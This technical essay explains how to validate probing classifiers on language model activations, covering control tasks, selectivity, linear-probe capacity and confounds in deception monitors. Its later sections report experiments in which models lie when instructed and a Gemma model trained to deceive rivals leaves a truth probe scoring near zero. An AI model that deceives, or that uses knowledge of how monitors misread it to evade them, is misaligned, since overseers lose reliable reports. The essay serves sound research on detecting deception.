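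They first compared this prompt-based probe with a linear probe and an MLP on a copy of GPT-2 whose parameters they had reset at random. Resetting removes what the network learned about language, so they reasoned that a good probe should do badly on it. The prompt-based probe reached 13.14% on the true part-of-speech tags, barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag. The linear probe reached 38.84% and the MLP 47.89%. On four other tasks, the prompt-based probe was also within half a percentage point of the accuracy from always guessing the most common label. It therefore seemed to learn the least on its own.

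Li and colleagues then gave each distinct word a random tag, as Hewitt and Liang had done, and the order reversed. The prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on these random tags, the highest of the three, which made it the least selective:

| Probe | True tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 7.66 |
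| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 35.76 |

They traced the contradiction to the assumption that control accuracy comes only from the probe. If it did, they argued, the probe should learn the random tags equally well from any representation. They tested this by repeating the control task on the random copy of GPT-2 (last column). Control accuracy fell by 66.8 points for the prompt-based probe, 23.9 for the MLP and 13.0 for the linear probe. They concluded that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe's expressivity.

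The MLP and the linear probe provide cleaner evidence because they are separate from the network they read. The prefix works by changing what GPT-2 computes, so it may fail on a random network because that network has no useful computations to steer. Li and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, though they say the question needs further study. They also point out that the prefix can't simply be less expressive, since it did best on the trained network and worst on the random one.

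This also weakens the case that the prompt-based probe is highly selective. Its control accuracy and its low score on the true tags with a random network both depend on the representation. Neither test isolates the probe, so the two results don't really contradict each other. The experiment is limited because Li and colleagues trained every probe for a single pass through the data. Longer training might have raised control accuracy on the random network and narrowed the gap.

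An untrained network doesn't always lower control accuracy. With ELMo, the untrained network had the highest control accuracy of the three representations. The results probably differ because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and left only the layers above them untrained, while Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's parameters. The trained vectors may have made words easier to tell apart.

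Comparing different probes on one representation still makes sense if they use the same training data. On ELMo1, the gap between the linear probe and MLP-1 must come from the probes and how they train. Selectivity also remains useful for a particular monitor, because its developer wants to know how much this probe could memorise from this representation with these data. But a probe that was selective on one model or layer may not be selective on another.

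### Why a linear probe can have a high capacity

Researchers often choose a linear probe to limit memorisation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which uses probes to study how language models count the characters in a word, says a single linear layer has the lowest possible capacity for memorisation. A linear probe is the simplest of the usual choices, but its capacity grows with the length of the representation. In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026), for example, a linear probe on 4,096 numbers from the language model Qwen3.5-9B has 4,097 parameters, one for each number and one constant.

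In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of assigning two labels to *n* points a hyperplane can separate. For points in *d* dimensions and a hyperplane through the origin, which corresponds to a linear probe without a constant, the number is

*C*(*n*, *d*) = 2 Σ (*n* − 1 choose *k*), for *k* from 0 to *d* − 1

where (*n* − 1 choose *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* items out of *n* − 1. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no *d* or fewer of them are linearly dependent.

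*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines Cover's argument, which adds the points one at a time. Take any labelling of the first *n* points that a hyperplane can separate, and add another point. If some hyperplane that produces this labelling also passes through the new point, tilting it slightly one way or the other puts the point on either side. Both labels are then possible for the new point, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise, the new point can have only one label. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through the new point removes one dimension of freedom, so there are *C*(*n*, *d* − 1) labellings that become two. This gives

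*C*(*n* + 1, *d*) = *C*(*n*, *d*) + *C*(*n*, *d* − 1)

and repeating the step leads to the formula. A constant in the probe counts as one more dimension, as in the version of the formula in *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013). Three scenarios represented by the numbers 1, 2 and 3 therefore have *d* = 2, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6, the number of labellings that a linear probe could learn in the earlier example.

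With 2,000 transcripts of 4,096 numbers each, the sum runs up to *k* = 4,095, but every term after *k* = 1,999 is zero because you can't pick more than 1,999 items from 1,999. The remaining terms count every selection from 1,999 items, so they add up to 2¹⁹⁹⁹. Doubling this gives 2²⁰⁰⁰, the number of ways to label 2,000 transcripts as "deceptive" or "honest". A linear probe can therefore fit every labelling, including one in which the developer flips a separate coin for each transcript.

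The same is true for any number of examples up to the number of dimensions. After that, the share of labellings that the probe can fit stays high for a while and then drops abruptly:

| Examples in 4,096 dimensions | Share of labellings a hyperplane can separate |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 100% |
| 8,000 | about 98% |
| 8,192 | 50% |
| 8,400 | about 1% |

The share is exactly half when there are twice as many examples as dimensions, a threshold that Cover called the separation capacity.

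Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was far beyond this threshold. It was trained on about 950,000 tokens, and ELMo represents each one with 1,024 numbers, so the probe could not have fitted an arbitrary label for every token. A monitor's developer may have only a few thousand examples, which constrain the same kind of probe much less. *Before the Choice* (2026), which looks for signs that a language model represents possible continuations in advance, trained its main probe on 2,625 examples, using representations of 5,376 numbers.

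Real representations may not be in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, show that if *n* points span only *r* dimensions, a hyperplane can separate at most *C*(*n*, *r*) of their possible labellings. If the 2,000 transcripts spanned only 500 dimensions, a linear probe could fit almost none of the possible labellings.

The spread of the data doesn't clearly show whether this limit applies. Li and Subramani found that a few directions accounted for over 90% of the variance in the middle layers of some models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. But Cover's count depends on whether the data vary at all in the other directions, not on how much. In principle, a probe can use large weights to separate examples by tiny differences in those directions. Weight decay discourages large weights, so a regularised probe may fit fewer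 labellings than Cover's formula allows.

When a monitor has fewer training examples than dimensions, perfect accuracy on those examples doesn't indicate whether the labels follow a pattern. The same is true of other probes with enough capacity. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained MLPs to predict a language model's correct answer from its intermediate layers, and counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. Of the 591 probes that reached at least 95% accuracy on their training data, 165 generalised and 426 had only memorised.

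Only held-out data can distinguish these cases. A probe with enough capacity to fit any labels may still generalise if the data contain a real pattern. In one experiment in *Before the Choice*, a control score rose from 0.394 to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 to 852 examples, and later reached 0.886 on families of examples that were new to the probe. These training sets are all small enough that a linear probe on 5,376 numbers could fit any labels perfectly, so training accuracy might not have changed.

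### Whether the probe did memorise

A high control accuracy shows that a probe could have memorised the true labels, but not that it did. The control accuracy comes from a separate probe trained on random labels, and that probe can succeed only by memorising. The probe trained on the true labels may have a general rule available, and training may find that rule first. Hewitt and Liang mention a 2017 paper in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that neural networks can fit completely random labels. The same kinds of networks also perform well on new data when trained on real labels, so their ability to memorise doesn't stop them from learning something more general.

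Two deception monitors could have the same selectivity even if one generalises to new scenarios much better than the other. Suppose both are 90% accurate on new runs of their training scenarios and have a control accuracy of 88%, which gives each a selectivity of 2 points. On scenarios that were not in the training data, one is 87% accurate and the other 52%. The first must have learned something that applies beyond its training scenarios, while the second probably memorised them.

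High control accuracy may not even mean that the probe can memorise. In one of Nadaf's tasks, the model names the colour of an object, and the probes were more than 82% accurate because they exploited how often each colour occurred. They were allowed ten guesses, so guessing the common colours was often enough. A control task led Nadaf to reject six of these results. But if the random labels are distributed like the real ones, the control probe can use the same shortcut without remembering any object. Control accuracy should therefore be compared with the score from always guessing the most common labels.

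To find out whether a probe memorised, a researcher has to test the probe trained on the true labels. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) proposes splitting the training sentences into two random halves and calling only one of them "seen". The difference between the probe's accuracy on seen and unseen words in the test set is the estimated effect of memorisation.

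This is more direct evidence than control accuracy, but a gap between seen and unseen words could have other causes. Unseen words tend to be rarer, and Li and Subramani found that their probes made most of their errors on rare lexemes and inflections. A fair comparison would need seen and unseen words of similar frequency. The method also detects only memorisation of whole words. A probe that has never seen "relabelling" may still recognise its ending from other words, and the paper leaves researchers to decide whether that is a problem.

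Another option is to keep units that appear in training out of the test set. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* tests its character-counting probes only on words absent from training. *Inside-Out* (2025) trains a linear probe to judge whether an answer to a factual question is correct, and filters the 2,000 training questions so that they share no facts with the test set. With such a split, memorised words or facts can't raise the score, so the researcher doesn't need to know how much the probe could memorise.

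Comparing results with and without repeated items can also show how much a probe relied on them. When Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed repeated items from their part-of-speech test data, a linear probe lost far more accuracy on a randomly initialised copy of BERT than on BERT itself, so it evidently relied on those items more when the network was untrained. But even the drop on BERT may overstate memorisation, because the remaining items may be harder.

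Familiar units can also provide evidence of memorisation if their true labels vary. A probe that has memorised "love" as a noun will mislabel it when it is a verb, so errors on the less common uses of familiar words would suggest memorisation. For the deception monitor, this test needs the same mixed scenarios as conditional probing. A probe that had only memorised scenarios would give every run of a mixed scenario the same label, so it would be right half the time if lies and honest answers were equally common.

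## What random labels can be attached to when examples do not repeat

Hewitt and Liang's control task is learnable only because words recur. Transcripts and chains of thought are usually unique, so a control task on them must attach its random labels to something else that recurs. Researchers have adapted the test in several ways, and these versions measure quite different things.

### Why the test needs repetition

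If every example is its own unit, no held-out example has a unit that appeared in training. The ceiling on control accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*, where *s* is the share of held-out examples whose unit appeared in training and *c* is chance accuracy. Here *s* is zero, so the ceiling is *c*, whatever the probe's capacity. With two equally common labels, a linear probe with 8,000 weights and an MLP with four million would both have a control accuracy of about 50%.

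Selectivity is then accuracy above chance. If chance is 50%, a probe that is 90% accurate has a selectivity of 40 points, however much it could memorise. Accuracy on shuffled training labels can still be used to measure a probe's capacity, as Pimentel and colleagues did in *Pareto Probing*, but selectivity uses held-out accuracy.

A control task doesn't need identical inputs. ELMo gives "ran" a different vector in each sentence, but the control task still works because a probe can identify the word from any of these vectors. Similarly, the 20 runs of a script in the deception example differ in wording but share a scenario.

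Some studies cite Hewitt and Liang but leave out the repeated unit. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, tested what language models encode about geography. In one task, an MLP read the representations of two country names and predicted whether the countries share a border. For the control, they permuted the labels at random, retrained the probe, and averaged the accuracy over ten repeats. Three of their six results were:

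| Model | True labels | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.856 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Word2Vec | 0.849 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 0.843 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Control accuracy is close to 0.5 for every model, as Liétard and colleagues say one would expect with random binary labels, so subtracting it from task accuracy adds only noise. BERT is slightly more accurate than Word2Vec but less selective, because its control accuracy happened to be 0.02 higher.

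Countries repeat here, since each belongs to many pairs. China has many neighbours and Iceland has none, so a probe could learn how often each country occurs in a bordering pair. Permuting the labels pair by pair destroys this pattern, so the control can't show how much the pattern helps the probe. A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's task would give each country another country's place on the map. For example, if China took Portugal's place, it would border only the country that took Spain's.

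### Continuous targets

Liétard and colleagues also predicted numbers, namely the coordinates and populations of 3,527 cities and 249 countries and territories. Accuracy doesn't apply to these targets, so they compared errors instead:

error reduction = 1 − (probe error / control error)

If the probe misses by 3,000 km on average and the control probe by 6,000 km, the error reduction is 0.5. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that matches the control, and negative for one that does worse. Because the error reduction is a ratio, it has no units, so researchers can compare a result measured in kilometres with one measured in numbers of people.

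On city coordinates, an MLP achieved an error reduction of 0.67 with Word2Vec, 0.59 with BERT-large, and 0.42 with GPT-2. The representations hold some information about location, but not much detail, since the average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 km.

Permuting continuous targets has the same limitation as permuting labels. The control probe can't learn the permuted location of a city it wasn't trained on, so the best it can do is predict a typical value, which under squared error is the mean. The control error is then about equal to the variance of the target. This makes the error reduction roughly *R*², the share of variance that the probe explains, which doesn't measure memorisation.

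The ratio can also be misleading when the control probe overfits. Suppose the target has a variance of 1 and the real probe has a squared error of 0.6. A control probe that predicts the mean has an error of 1, which gives an error reduction of 0.4. If the control probe instead fits noise in its training data and has an error of 1.5, the error reduction rises to 0.6, although the real probe is no better. Something like this seems to have happened with GPT-2. When a linear probe predicted the populations of countries, GPT-2 had the highest error reduction of the six models (0.37) but the largest error. Liétard and colleagues attribute the high error reduction to GPT-2's high control error. Researchers should therefore report both errors with the ratio.

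### Shuffled labels beside a text-only baseline

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied how language models assign responsibility and blame. They trained linear probes to predict five properties of a person's conduct, such as whether the person acted intentionally or could have foreseen the harm. Their controlled scenarios belong to eight types, with settings such as a company or a laboratory. They trained each probe on seven types and had it predict labels for the eighth, so memorising scenarios could not help it.

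In one control, Yu and colleagues shuffled the training labels but not the test labels. They use this control to check that a good score depends on the link between labels and representations, and not on label balance or the way they fit the probe. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance in all five models, while probes trained on the real labels approached 90% for intention and obligation in three of them. These figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, for which chance is 50%.

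This control would stay near chance even if scenarios did repeat. A probe that perfectly memorised the shuffled labels would reproduce them on the test data, where they would match the true labels only by chance. To detect memorisation, a researcher has to give each repeated unit the same random label in the training and test data.

Yu and colleagues also used a control that can show whether a scenario's wording is enough to predict its label, which shuffling cannot. They trained the same kind of classifier on the scenario's text, represented by how often it contains each sequence of three to five characters. This classifier has no access to the language model, so any success must come from the wording. The probes outperformed it in most layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Yu and colleagues do not claim this for the two smallest models.

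The comparison probably favors the probes, for two reasons. First, the text classifier receives only the scenario, while each label describes one person in it. In one scenario, a general orders a strike without knowing that workers are in the building, but the platoon leader and the soldier below him do know. The text classifier gives all three the same prediction, so it must be wrong about at least one. Second, the probes use a representation from the end of the model's written reasoning, which may state who knew what. A fairer baseline would also give the text classifier the question and this reasoning.

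### Moving whole sequences of labels

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small networks on synthetic sequences and probed them at every position. In the parity task, the input is a string of bits, and the label at each position is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 otherwise, so the string 0110 has the labels 0, 1, 0, 0. In a second task, the label is the nesting depth in a sequence of brackets, and in a third, it is the running product of a series of permutations, which can take six values.

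Labels in the same sequence are related, since nesting depth changes by exactly one at each step. Jiang therefore moved whole sequences of labels from one input to another, so that 0110 might receive the labels of 1010. This keeps the relation between neighbouring labels and the frequency of each label at each position. Jiang used ten permutations across three training seeds and compared the control probes with a baseline that knows only the position:

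| Task | Uniform guessing | Position baseline | Control probes | Real probes (best layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.498–0.502 | 1.000 |
| Nesting depth | 0.091 | 0.242 | 0.242–0.243 | 1.000 |
| Permutations | 0.167 | 0.177 | 0.175–0.179 | 0.938 or higher |

The position baseline matters most for nesting depth. There are eleven possible depths, so uniform guessing would be right 9% of the time. But the depth after the first bracket is always 1, and some depths are more common at later positions too. Someone who compared the control with uniform guessing might conclude that the probes had memorised something, when they had only learned how common each depth is at each position.

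Jiang presents this check as selectivity, following Hewitt and Liang. However, the inputs are random strings of 40 symbols, which almost never repeat in full, so the random labels aren't attached to anything that recurs. The control probes could learn only position, whatever their capacity. This also explains why Jiang found the same control accuracy in every layer, whereas Hewitt and Liang's fell from layer to layer as words became harder to identify.

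The control rules out some errors. If position alone had explained the real probes' success, or if the software had leaked test labels to the probe, the control probes would probably have scored higher. The control doesn't rule out shortcuts that depend on the content of a sequence. In a separate experiment, Jiang probed for which of two types of bracket was still open at a given point. A classifier given only the count of each symbol was 75% accurate. Jiang then built a test set where the counts didn't help, and this classifier scored exactly 50%. On that test set, probes on the third of four layers of a Transformer trained to predict the bracket type still reached 96%.

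### Positions as the repeated unit

No two chains of thought are the same, but every chain has a first token, a tenth token and so on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses these positions as repeated units. The researchers took a representation from one point in a model's chain of thought and inserted it into a second run, where the same model had to answer the same question directly. They labelled the representation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if not. For each of 25 reasoning tasks, they trained a linear probe to predict this label and tested it only on questions not in its training data.

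Representations from earlier in the chain are more likely to be recovering, so a probe could score well just by estimating position. The researchers ran two controls for this. In the one mentioned earlier, every position has a fixed random label, so that all representations from position 57 might be "recovering" and all those from position 58 "failed". In the other, they shuffled the real labels among the representations at each position. Position 57 then keeps its true success rate, but which questions succeed there is random. The average AUROCs over the 25 tasks were:

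| Model | Real labels | Random label for each position | Labels shuffled within each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The fixed labels are the closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's task. They measure how well the probe can attach arbitrary labels to positions, which requires telling position 57 from position 58. But if the real success rates change gradually with position, a probe might be able to exploit them just by detecting that a representation comes from early in the chain. It could therefore do badly on the fixed labels and still use position as a shortcut.

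Shuffling labels within each position tests this shortcut, because only position still predicts the labels. On average, position alone gave an AUROC only slightly above 0.5, so it explains little of the probes' success. The results varied by model and task. On multistep arithmetic with LLaMA, the shuffled control reached about 0.70, compared with 0.88 for the real probe. Qwen's probe for questions about causation had an AUROC of 0.52, slightly worse than the control with fixed random labels.

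Neither control can detect shortcuts unrelated to position, such as the kind of token the model was writing or signs that the question is easy, because randomising the labels also breaks their link with these properties.

The researchers also tested each probe on the other 24 tasks. They used only the shuffled control for these tests, because they had drawn new random labels for the positions in each task, and learning one task's labels doesn't help with another's. The control with random labels for positions would have been informative if they had used the same labels for every task. The shuffled control scored 0.518 for LLaMA and 0.507 for Qwen in these tests, while the real probes averaged 0.663 and 0.630.

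### Substituting words

A probe for sentence structure can rely on pairs of words that often occur together, such as "drink" and "coffee". It might link these two as verb and object in any sentence that contains both. A control that gives each word type one random label doesn't test for this, because the repeated unit is the pair.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, address this bias with a control that combines random word substitution and random label matching. Replacing "coffee" in "drink coffee" with a random word removes the familiar pair. Ma and colleagues report that their control made different probing methods agree more with one another and generalise better to new kinds of text. Any such substitution is limited because it also changes what the network reads. If a probe does worse on "drink gravel", it may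 have relied on the familiar pair, or the network itself may represent odd sentences less clearly.

### A monitor with 60 scenarios

The choice of repeated unit can completely change the result for a monitor. In an invented example, a developer writes 60 scenarios and collects 50 responses to each. The model always lies in 27 scenarios, never lies in another 27, and lies in half of its responses to the remaining six. Overall, half of the 3,000 responses are deceptive.

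The developer first holds out 10 responses from each scenario and trains the probe on the other 40. The probe is right on 576 of the 600 held-out responses, or 96%. For the control task, the developer randomly labels half of the scenarios "deceptive" and half "honest", and gives all 50 responses to a scenario the same label. The control probe predicts the assigned label for 558 of the held-out responses, or 93%.

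The developer then holds out 12 whole scenarios at a time and trains on the other 48, repeating this five times so that each scenario is held out once. The probe is now 71% accurate. The control probe is 50% accurate, because the random labels of the training scenarios carry no information about the labels of the held-out ones.

| What the developer holds out | What gets a random label | True labels | Control | Selectivity |
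|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | Each scenario | 96% | 93% | 3 points |
| Responses | Each response | 96% | 50% | 46 points |
| Scenarios | Each scenario | 71% | 50% | 21 points |

Selectivity rises from 3 to 21 points when the developer holds out scenarios, even though the probe is 25 points less accurate, because the two figures measure different things. When the same scenarios appear in the training and test sets, the control probe can reuse what it has memorised, and its 93% accuracy means that memorisation could account for nearly all of the monitor's accuracy. Memorisation doesn't help either probe on new scenarios, so the control probe scores at chance and the 21 points are just the monitor's accuracy above chance.

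The middle row shows the result when the developer shuffles the labels of individual responses. The monitor seems highly selective, at 46 points, although the data and the probe are the same as in the first row. This is the most misleading of the three results because the control task looks successful but can't detect memorisation.

The 71% is the most useful number in the table for a monitor that will be used in new situations. It also shows that the probe learned more than a list of scenarios, which the selectivity of 3 points could not establish. The first control is still useful because it shows that the 96% may not hold elsewhere. If there are too few data to hold out whole scenarios, that control may be the only available evidence of this risk.

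The six mixed scenarios cause a small problem for the first control. A probe that had memorised every scenario would be right on all 540 held-out responses from the other scenarios and on half of the 60 from the mixed ones, which is 95%. It would score 100% on the control task, where no scenario has mixed labels, so its selectivity would be −5. The developer can avoid this by using Jiang's method of moving each scenario's whole set of 50 labels to another scenario. Six scenarios then have mixed labels in the control as well, and the probe would score 95% on both tasks.

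Scenarios may also share a larger unit. Suppose the 60 scenarios come from six workplaces, with ten scenarios each, and the model lies mostly in three of them. Holding out scenarios doesn't stop the probe from learning which workplaces go with lying, because each workplace still occurs in the training data. The developer can prevent this by holding out whole workplaces, just as Yu and colleagues held out whole types of scenario. The developer could also give each workplace a random label, but there are only 20 ways to label three of the six workplaces as deceptive, and one of them is the true pattern, so the control can easily resemble the real task by accident.

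### Balance and tuning

Each label should be about as common in the control task as in the real one. If 95% of the true labels are "honest" but the random labels are split evenly, always guessing the more common label gives 95% accuracy on the real task and 50% on the control. A probe that learned nothing from the representation could then have a selectivity of 45 points. Permuting the labels across units of equal size preserves the balance.

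Balancing the random labels exactly across all scenarios can push control accuracy below 50% when whole scenarios are held out, which inflates selectivity. If 30 of the 60 scenarios have the random label "deceptive" and eight of those are among the 12 held-out ones, the training data contain 22 deceptive scenarios and 26 honest ones. A probe that learned only these frequencies would always predict "honest" and be right on four of the 12 held-out scenarios. Balancing the labels separately in the training and held-out scenarios avoids this.

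The control probe also needs comparable tuning. The chain-of-thought study chose the strength of the weight penalty for each real probe and reused it for the controls. This measures how well a probe with the monitor's settings can learn random labels. But a penalty that suits real labels may be too strong for learning hundreds of arbitrary ones, so the control might score higher if tuned separately. Separate tuning would give a developer a better estimate of the most this kind of probe could memorise.

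Choosing a layer is also part of tuning. If the developer tries 30 layers and reports the best one, some of its lead may be luck. Each control should go through the same search and be scored on its best layer for the random labels.

### Repeats and p-values

A single random labelling can give an atypical result. Suppose the developer holds out whole scenarios and the control probe gives all 50 responses to a scenario the same label. The probe's accuracy then depends on 60 coin flips rather than 3,000, so the standard deviation of that accuracy is about 6.5 percentage points. One labelling could easily produce 44% and the next 56%. Averaging over ten labellings reduces the standard deviation to about 2 points.

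Repeats also allow a significance test. The developer runs *m* random labellings and counts the number *b* on which the probe scores at least as high as on the true labels. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + *b*) / (1 + *m*)

If the true labels had no connection with the representations, they would be another random labelling, and their score would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1 + *m* scores. If there are no ties, the chance that at most *b* of the random scores match or beat it is then (1 + *b*) / (1 + *m*). The simpler fraction *b*/*m* would give a p-value of zero whenever no random labelling did as well, which would wrongly suggest that chance could not have produced the true labels' score.

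With *m* repeats, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(1 + *m*). For ten repeats that is 1/11, or about 0.09, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 repeats, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. In the example, 71% is more than three standard deviations above 50%, so the result is very unlikely to be luck, but ten repeats are too few to give a p-value of 0.05 or lower. Liétard and colleagues' ten repeats are enough to estimate an average control score but not for a significance test at this level. Jiang uses the formula for a different test, which compares the effect of deleting the probe's direction from the network with the effect of deleting random directions. With 500 random directions, the smallest possible p-value was about 0.002.

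A developer who runs several tests needs more random labellings. With a separate test for each of ten layers, a standard correction requires a p-value of 0.005 or less for the strongest result, which takes at least 199 labellings. Running that many is usually practical for a linear probe, because the developer computes the representations only once.

Here too, the random labels have to belong to the same unit, the scenario. If the developer shuffled labels across individual responses, control accuracy over the 3,000 held-out responses would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, and an accuracy of 55% on new scenarios would seem to be more than five standard deviations above chance. With one label for each scenario, 55% is less than one standard deviation above chance, and the developer would have no good evidence that the monitor works on new scenarios.

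## Can a selective monitor still track the wrong concept?

By holding out whole scenarios, a developer can make sure that a monitor's score doesn't come from memorising them. But the monitor may still track a confound that runs through all the scenarios. In the deception example, half of the scripts direct the model to lie and half direct it to tell the truth, so a probe could learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie. If the model always obeys, the 2,000 transcripts fill only two of the four possible cells:

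| | The model lies | The model tells the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to lie | 1,000 | 0 |
| Instruction to be honest | 0 | 1,000 |

The labels "had an instruction to lie" and "lied" are then the same for every transcript. Training uses only the representations and the labels, so a developer who trains a lie detector and an instruction detector with the same settings gets the same probe twice. If it is 90% accurate on held-out transcripts as a lie detector, it is also 90% accurate as an instruction detector.

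The control task can't distinguish the two detectors because it uses neither label. If control accuracy is 52%, both detectors have a selectivity of 38 points. Changing the kind of probe or the repeated unit would change both figures equally. New scenarios don't help if their transcripts fall into the same two cells. The argument also applies to codelength and the gain from a control function, since these depend only on the representations and labels. Only transcripts from the two empty cells can show which property the probe detects.

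### When the labels agree most of the time

In practice, models sometimes disobey. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls complete agreement between two labels *perfect aliasing* and gives a formula for the general case. If every episode occurs once with an honest instruction and once with a deceptive one, the labels agree at the rate

γ = ½[(1 − *d*_honest) + *d*_deceptive]

where *d*_honest is how often the model lies despite the honest instruction, and *d*_deceptive is how often it lies when the deceptive instruction asks it to. With the honest instruction, the labels agree when the model tells the truth. With the deceptive one, they agree when it lies.

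In Jayabahu's tests, the language models Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B always obeyed the default wording of both instructions, so γ was 1. Llama-3.1-8B lied in 11.8% of episodes with the honest instruction and in 68.8% with the deceptive one, so its γ was 0.785.

An agreement rate below 1 limits how much of a probe's accuracy a confound can explain. If the rate is 0.95, a perfect instruction detector would be 95% accurate as a lie detector, so a probe that is 98% accurate must be detecting something else as well. That probe is wrong on only 2% of transcripts, so it must be right about the lie on at least three fifths of the 5% where the labels disagree.

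This comparison needs enough disagreements to be reliable. If 25 is the minimum, as in Jayabahu's example, the developer needs about 500 transcripts at a γ of 0.95 and 2,500 at 0.99. At a γ of 1 there are no disagreements, so the developer can't make the comparison with any number of transcripts.

### Detecting the instruction instead of the lie

Many deception probes learn from pairs of instructions. In a method that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, researchers insert the same true statement as the model's answer after two prompts, one asking the model to play an honest person and the other a deceptive one. The probe learns to predict which prompt preceded the statement. A developer can't build a useful control task from only two prompts, because any balanced random labelling of them either matches the true labels or swaps them.

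Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, had transcripts from one of the empty cells. Kumar trained linear probes on four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive examples. The two groups differed only in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. In 29% to 41% of the deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer although the prompt told it to lie. A lie detector should score worse on these examples, but the AUROCs hardly differed:

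| Model | The model lied | The model answered correctly despite the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Kumar concludes that the probe detects the "deceptive prompt regime", the model's state when it works under such a prompt. That state might include an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, or it might be only a trace of the prompt's wording. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and a control task wouldn't have either. The permutation test Kumar describes checks whether the main directions of variation in the activations are statistically significant, which is a separate question.

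Jayabahu found that a probe can do well on this kind of task when there are no lies to detect. In one experiment the inserted answers named no value, so they could not be false. The probe still distinguished honest from deceptive instructions with an AUROC of at least 0.989 when Jayabahu split the examples at random.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, had the same gap in its data and filled it. The researchers collected 8,916 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts. The 15 characters included a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a loyal Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. The assistant's answers were always true and the characters' always false, so the system prompt alone predicted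 the label.

To remove this clue, von Klinski and colleagues inserted both answers after the character's prompt. They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. Four of the results for Llama, as AUROCs averaged over the 15 characters, were:

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 |
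| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Role-play with an incentive to lie or be truthful | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |

The first two probes fell below chance. The last probe, trained on data in which the system prompt doesn't predict the label, was almost unaffected, as we would expect if the others relied partly on the prompt. However, the true answer is also out of character after the flat-earther's prompt, and the model would be unlikely to produce it, so the drop could have several causes. The main experiments include no random-label control, but none of these causes would have affected one.

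### Detecting the expected answer instead of the true one

A developer may have no examples of deception, only conversations in which the model behaved well. Jayabahu studied a truth probe trained only on such conversations. The experiment is a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. A model that plays well gives an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. It answers with a letter, and the letters that stand for 0 and 1 change in every trial, so the probe can't succeed by detecting a particular letter.

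The true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same on ally trials and always opposite on rival trials. A probe that learned from ally trials could follow either, and its scores on rival trials would be opposite in the two cases. Reversing the labels reverses every pair that the AUROC compares, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the required answer add up to 1 on rival trials.

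Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals on every evaluated trial. At the final layer, a truth probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs. A second probe, fitted on ally and rival trials together, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same held-out activations, so the true bit was still linearly decodable. A developer who saw only the first figure might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

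The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not explain all of the improvement. The probe may also have read a copy of the bit that the model retained from the prompt, which states it. To test this, Jayabahu tried questions where the model has to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. When Gemma was instructed to deceive rivals, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which makes simple copying from the prompt less likely. However, reinforcement learning didn't produce a model that reliably deceived rivals in this version of the game, so the most striking result applies only to bits that the prompt states.

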